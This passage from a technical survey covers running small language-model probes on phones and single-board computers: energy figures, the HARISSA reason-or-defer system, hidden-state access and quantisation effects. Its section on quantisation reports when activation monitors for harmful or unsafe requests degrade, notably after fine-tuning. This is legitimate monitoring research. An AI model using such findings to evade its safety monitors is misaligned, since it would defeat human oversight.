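Heads that end the computation also need different training from probes, so a probe added to a finished network is likely to be a poor early exit. When Crupi and colleagues froze the network and trained only the early exits, as one would train a probe, exit 3 was right 58.3% of the time. Training all the exits together with the network raised this to 77.8% and lowered the final accuracy by only 0.2 points.

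Running the network is also only part of a device's energy use. Crupi and colleagues estimate that sending one result by long-range radio takes 2 millijoules, about as much as running the full network. For a device that classifies 24 images a day on a 1,000-millijoule battery, they calculate a battery life of 11.4 days with early exits, and the same calculation gives about 10 days without them. A monitor that never shortens the computation could still save energy if the device didn't transmit answers the monitor flagged as unreliable. A monitor that used 7% of the network's energy would save as much as it used if it prevented about one transmission in 14.

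## Probes on phones, laptops and single-board computers

Phones, laptops and single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi can run language models with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A probe on such a model uses very little energy and can save a lot by showing when the model doesn't need to reason at length. Getting hidden states out of the software and chips these devices use is a harder problem than energy use.

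### Energy per token

Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, measured the energy use of a whole Raspberry Pi 5 while it ran Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared the computer's own processor with an attached Hailo-10H neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built to run neural networks, using the same 30 text prompts for both.

| | Processor (CPU) | NPU |
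|---|---|---|
| Average power | 8.66 W | 5.97 W |
| Speed | 8.1 tokens/s | 22.3 tokens/s |
| Energy per generated token | 1,156 mJ | 425 mJ |
| Energy of a one-token reply | 7.15 J | 8.69 J |

The Pi draws about 4 watts even when idle. The figures per generated token include this draw and a share of the energy used to read the prompt. The NPU uses more energy than the CPU to start a request, so its advantage grows with the length of the reply. The NPU's average fell from 587 mJ per token on short prompts, which get short replies, to 323 mJ on long prompts.

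*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher energy use on the same computer. On the Pi's CPU, models with 1.5 billion parameters used 33 to 36 joules per token, about 30 times as much as Liao and colleagues measured, and generated only 0.3 tokens per second. Both studies stored the weights in the same 4-bit format but ran the models with different software. Since Liao and colleagues got 8 tokens per second from the same chip, the slower result probably reflects the software or set-up. Both studies found that the NPU saves energy. The estimates below use the lower energy figures, which make a probe's share of the energy look larger.

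### Estimating a probe's energy

None of these measurements included a probe, but the time a probe takes gives a rough idea of its energy use. Chakrabarti, Sharma and Xiong (2026), in *HoliBench*, compared energy with running time on two desktop GPUs, a Jetson AGX Orin and a Mac Mini. On each device, energy rose in a straight line with time across models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Average power therefore depends mostly on the device:

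probe energy ≈ device power × time the probe adds

That comparison didn't include the Raspberry Pi, but Liao and colleagues found that power on the Pi's NPU varied by less than 5% across requests of different lengths, so the rule seems reasonable there too.

Khatri's eight small probe networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token on a laptop. If they took the same time on the Pi's CPU, they would use about 11 mJ per token, or 1% of the model's energy. If they took five times as long, they would use 55 mJ, or 5%. These estimates are probably high, since a small probe is unlikely to keep all four of the Pi's cores busy.

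A probe that runs once or twice per reply uses almost no energy by comparison. At 1 millisecond per reading, a generous estimate, two readings would use about 0.017 joules, while a 565-token reply uses about 650 joules. The number of tokens the model writes affects energy use far more. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a reasoning model that wrote several hundred tokens before producing a single classification label and used about ten times as much energy as other models of similar size.

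### HARISSA: answer, reason longer or defer

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to decide when a small model should reason. It is for settings such as clinics, where patient data must stay on the device and no larger cloud model is available. The model can answer directly with a short explanation, reason at length before answering, or leave the question to a person.

HARISSA uses two kinds of linear probe. The prefill probe reads the hidden state at the last prompt token and estimates the probability p that a given way of answering will succeed. The answer probe reads the hidden state at the last token of a finished answer and estimates the probability q that it is correct. Three thresholds turn these probabilities into decisions:

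1. If p for a direct answer is below the skip threshold, the model goes straight to reasoning.
2. Otherwise it answers directly. If q is at or above the fall-through threshold, it keeps that answer. If not, it discards the answer and reasons.
3. If q for the chosen answer is below the deferral threshold, the system withholds the answer and passes the question to a person.

Suppose the skip threshold is 0.2 and the other two are 0.6. A question with p = 0.5 gets a direct answer. If that answer has q = 0.4, the model reasons and writes a new one. The user sees the new answer if its q is 0.7, but a person takes over if its q is 0.5.

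Alkiek and colleagues choose the thresholds by minimising a combined cost on held-out questions:

cost = share of wrong answers + λ · average seconds + μ · share of questions deferred

For the main results, they switched deferral off and set λ to 0.001, so that ten seconds of waiting counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy. The model was Qwen 3.5 4B. All three datasets are multiple-choice. MedQA and MedMCQA contain medical exam questions, and BBH contains general reasoning problems. The table also includes two earlier methods. FrugalGPT grades each answer with a separate text classifier, and Self-REF trains the model to write a token that expresses its confidence.

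| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 78.8%, 9.8 s | 63.6%, 7.8 s | 82.2%, 5.7 s |
| Always reason | 86.2%, 81.0 s | 68.6%, 66.4 s | 90.6%, 44.9 s |
| FrugalGPT | 85.6%, 70.6 s | 63.9%, 8.7 s | 83.2%, 8.2 s |
| Self-REF | 84.5%, 45.0 s | 66.7%, 33.9 s | 85.7%, 12.2 s |
| HARISSA | 85.7%, 33.0 s | 68.5%, 38.4 s | 88.7%, 11.7 s |

On MedQA, the combined cost is 0.222 for never reasoning, 0.219 for always reasoning and 0.176 for HARISSA, which reasoned on 29% of the questions. Reasoning on a random 29% would give about 80.9% accuracy in 30 seconds, so nearly five points of HARISSA's accuracy come from using the probe to choose the questions. Alkiek and colleagues describe HARISSA as 2.7 times faster than always reasoning, which is the average of the speedups on the three tasks. The ratio of total times across the three tasks is 2.3.

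These results came from the answer probe alone. The best skip threshold for the single 4B model was 0 on every task, so the prefill probe never caused a skip. Skipping a direct answer on MedQA saves 9.8 seconds if the system would have discarded that answer but wastes 71 seconds if it would have kept it, so skipping saves time on average only when the chance of discarding is above 88%. The prefill probe's AUROC on MedQA was only 0.63, compared with 0.83 for the answer probe, so it can rarely predict a discard with that much certainty. However, removing the skip step, which should have changed nothing, gave 86.6% in 39.7 seconds. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

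The prefill probe was useful on a server with four sizes of the model, where the system could skip the smallest size after only reading the prompt. It raised MedQA accuracy from 75.5% to 81.8% and slightly reduced the time.

HARISSA fine-tunes the model before fitting probes to it. Alkiek and colleagues had the model answer every training question both ways, more than 10,000 questions for MedQA, and marked the answers. They then used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so that the model's hidden states would predict those marks. This raised the answer probe's AUROC for direct MedQA answers from 0.72 to 0.84 and changed answer accuracy by at most 1.7 points on any task.

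With probes on the original model, the system took 36.5 seconds on MedQA and scored 83.2%, still well above the score without reasoning. On MedMCQA, it scored 63.0%, no better than without reasoning.

**Deferral.** With deferral on, the system passed 8.7% of MedQA questions to a person, and wrong answers fell from 14.3% to 9.7% of all questions. The model had got about half of the deferred questions wrong, so the person also had to handle many that it had got right. On BBH, the system deferred 4.2% of questions, and the model had got more than nine in ten of those wrong.

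Alkiek and colleagues calculated latency by multiplying the number of tokens by the speed they had measured on an A40, a data-centre GPU, with the model in a 16-bit format. They didn't measure it on a phone or laptop. The ratios between methods should be about the same on other devices, since generating tokens takes nearly all the time, but the best thresholds may differ.

The A40 took 17 milliseconds per token, while the Pi's CPU took about 124, even with a smaller model. At the Pi's speed, never reasoning would take 71 seconds per MedQA question, HARISSA would take 239, and always reasoning would take 586. With the same penalty per second of waiting, the combined penalties would be about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.72, so never reasoning would beat HARISSA with its present thresholds. The thresholds therefore need tuning on the device that will run the model.

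The savings also depend on the model. With Gemma 4, reasoning on MedQA took only about 1.5 times as long as answering directly. Across the three tasks, HARISSA was on average only 1.1 times faster than always reasoning. With Cogito, an 8-billion-parameter model, HARISSA used reasoning for every MedQA question and saved nothing.

### Getting hidden states out of the device

The Hailo NPU runs a binary compiled for the chip rather than a model's original code. Liao and colleagues reached it through a chat-style interface that takes prompts and returns text. Renney and colleagues used Hailo's own server in a similar way, and used another vendor's runtime, StackFlow, for a smaller NPU. Neither study tried to read hidden states. Attaching a probe would probably require recompiling the model with either the hidden state or the probe's score as an extra output. Returning only the score would move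 less data, but changing the probe could then mean recompiling the model again.

The alternative is to run the model on the CPU, where more of its computation is accessible. This can use more energy than the probe saves. HARISSA's average time on MedQA corresponds to about 1,920 tokens per question, compared with 4,723 for always reasoning. Multiplying these by the Pi's energy per token gives a rough estimate:

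| | Always reason | Reason when the probe advises it |
|---|---|---|
| Pi's CPU | 5,460 J | 2,220 J |
| Pi's NPU | 2,010 J | 820 J |

The token counts come from a 4-billion-parameter model and the energy figures from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the real totals would be higher. Comparisons between rows are more reliable. Reasoning every time on the NPU uses slightly less energy than probe-guided reasoning on the CPU, so the probe saves energy on a device like this only if it can read the model's activations on the NPU, or if the model would have run on the CPU anyway.

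Heat is another reason to prefer the NPU. In 30-minute sessions with a related model that also processes images, the Pi's CPU came within a degree or so of its temperature limit and slowed by 24%. The NPU stayed more than 30 degrees below the limit and kept its speed.

llama.cpp is a common open-source inference engine for CPUs, and it also runs on phones. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) used it to run eight models on an ordinary Galaxy S25 Ultra. llama.cpp's support for accessing hidden states is growing, mostly because methods for faster generation need them. In one such method, EAGLE3, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them. The llama.cpp code for EAGLE3 reads features from chosen layers of the main model to guide the draft, and a probe needs the same kind of access.

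Access to hidden states from outside the engine is less settled. In June 2026, llama.cpp's developers discussed functions that let a program read and set the hidden states used to predict several tokens ahead. am17an (2026), a contributor, proposed a single interface for models that supply this state before their final rescaling step and those that supply it after. The lead maintainer agreed to put the functions in an extension file for now, and noted that the state's position would depend on each model's implementation. A probe trained on one version of the state could fail on the other, so the probe's developer has to check which one a model supplies. The functions also don't help with a probe that reads a middle layer.

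Attention weights, which one version of ReProbe reads, are harder to get. QuentinFuxa, in *llama : add attention weights extraction API [EXPERIMENTAL]*, proposes extracting them through a callback inside the engine, without splitting the engine's computation into separate pieces. The proposal is still open.

### Whether probes survive quantisation

On a small device, a probe trained on a 16-bit model may have to read a 4-bit copy of that model. Quantisation adds a small error e to each hidden state, which changes the score of a linear probe with weights w by w·e. If all scores fall by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but fewer cases exceed a fixed threshold.

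Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on 16-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to altered versions of the same models. The probes read the last prompt token at one of six layers to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or unsafe requests as opposed to safe ones that resemble them. A large drop means the AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and a failure means it ended below 0.70.

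| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights (bitsandbytes) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation alone did probes little harm, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes that Duan retrained on the fine-tuned models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there but in a different direction. Realigning the new hidden states with the old ones, which needs no labels, fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. HARISSA avoids the problem by fitting its probes after fine-tuning.

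These probes classified prompts, so the results may not hold for probes that judge reasoning. Duan tested the methods in the second and third rows only on the 7-billion-parameter model. The Hailo chip uses 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, a combination the table doesn't include.

Quantisation may affect smaller models more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) used AUROC to measure how well internal readings separated dangerous prompts from safe ones. Quantising to 8 bits changed the AUROC by less than 0.011 in every model, but quantising to 4 bits lowered it by 0.041 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The changes were small in the Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

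Evidence from larger models is more reassuring. In *DECK* (2026), the last-layer hidden states of 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and probes fitted to each gave matching results. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained and tested linear probes entirely on 4-bit models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00. However, the answers came from the datasets, which makes the task easier than judging a model's own answers, and the study did not include 16-bit versions for comparison.

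Much stronger compression can destroy what a probe would read. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) used the logit lens to track the correct answer to factual questions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The 8-bit model behaved almost exactly like the 16-bit one. In the 4-bit model, the correct answer was visible, but noise sometimes overtook it in later layers. In the 2-bit model, the correct answer's probability stayed near zero at every layer.

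General quality scores can miss such damage. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studied models with 4-bit activations. Scores for two ways of quantising Qwen3-1.7B differed by only 0.015 on common-sense questions but by 0.247 on questions about long texts. A developer therefore needs to test the probe itself on the quantised model and set its threshold again.

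A probe could also be designed to tolerate changes to the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, from Qualcomm's AI research group, presents probes that represent each input by the angles between its hidden states and those of several hundred fixed example texts. When the model changes, the developer reruns the examples, which need no labels, and keeps the same probe. These probes held up better after model updates than ordinary ones. When moved to a different model, they kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, so a score of 0.90 would fall to about 0.84.

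This flexibility takes memory because the main version compares all layers at once. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers of 4,096 entries, it stores 131,072 numbers per example, or about 79 MB for 300 examples in 16 bits. A linear probe takes 8 KB. Each reading takes about 39 million MACs, or 0.5% of what the model needs for one token, which is acceptable once per reply but wasteful at every token.

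### Alternatives that need no hidden states

App developers who can't access a model's hidden states can use other methods to detect made-up answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) audits four of these methods on 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and leaves internal-state probes for future work.

Three of the four detectors have the model write five more answers, then check whether the answers agree. The fourth uses only the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. The simplest agreement check, which compares the wording of the answers, came first on Llama with an AUROC of 0.84 and third on Qwen with 0.87. The token probabilities scored 0.72 on Llama and 0.89 on Qwen. The two models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, so the margins of error are wide and the order of the detectors is uncertain.

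The methods differ more clearly in energy use. Generating five extra answers of 100 tokens each on the Pi's CPU would use about 580 joules. Token probabilities, like a probe, need no extra text, so they are the baseline that a probe on a small device has to beat.

Alkiek and colleagues made a similar comparison with HARISSA. They ranked its answers by the answer probe or by the model's own probabilities, then deferred the lowest 10%. On BBH with the 4B model, the probe left wrong answers on 4.9% of questions, compared with 7.6% for the probability of the whole answer. The probe left the fewest wrong answers in five of the six combinations of task and setting. The researchers had fine-tuned these models to make their states readable, and they didn't test quantised versions.
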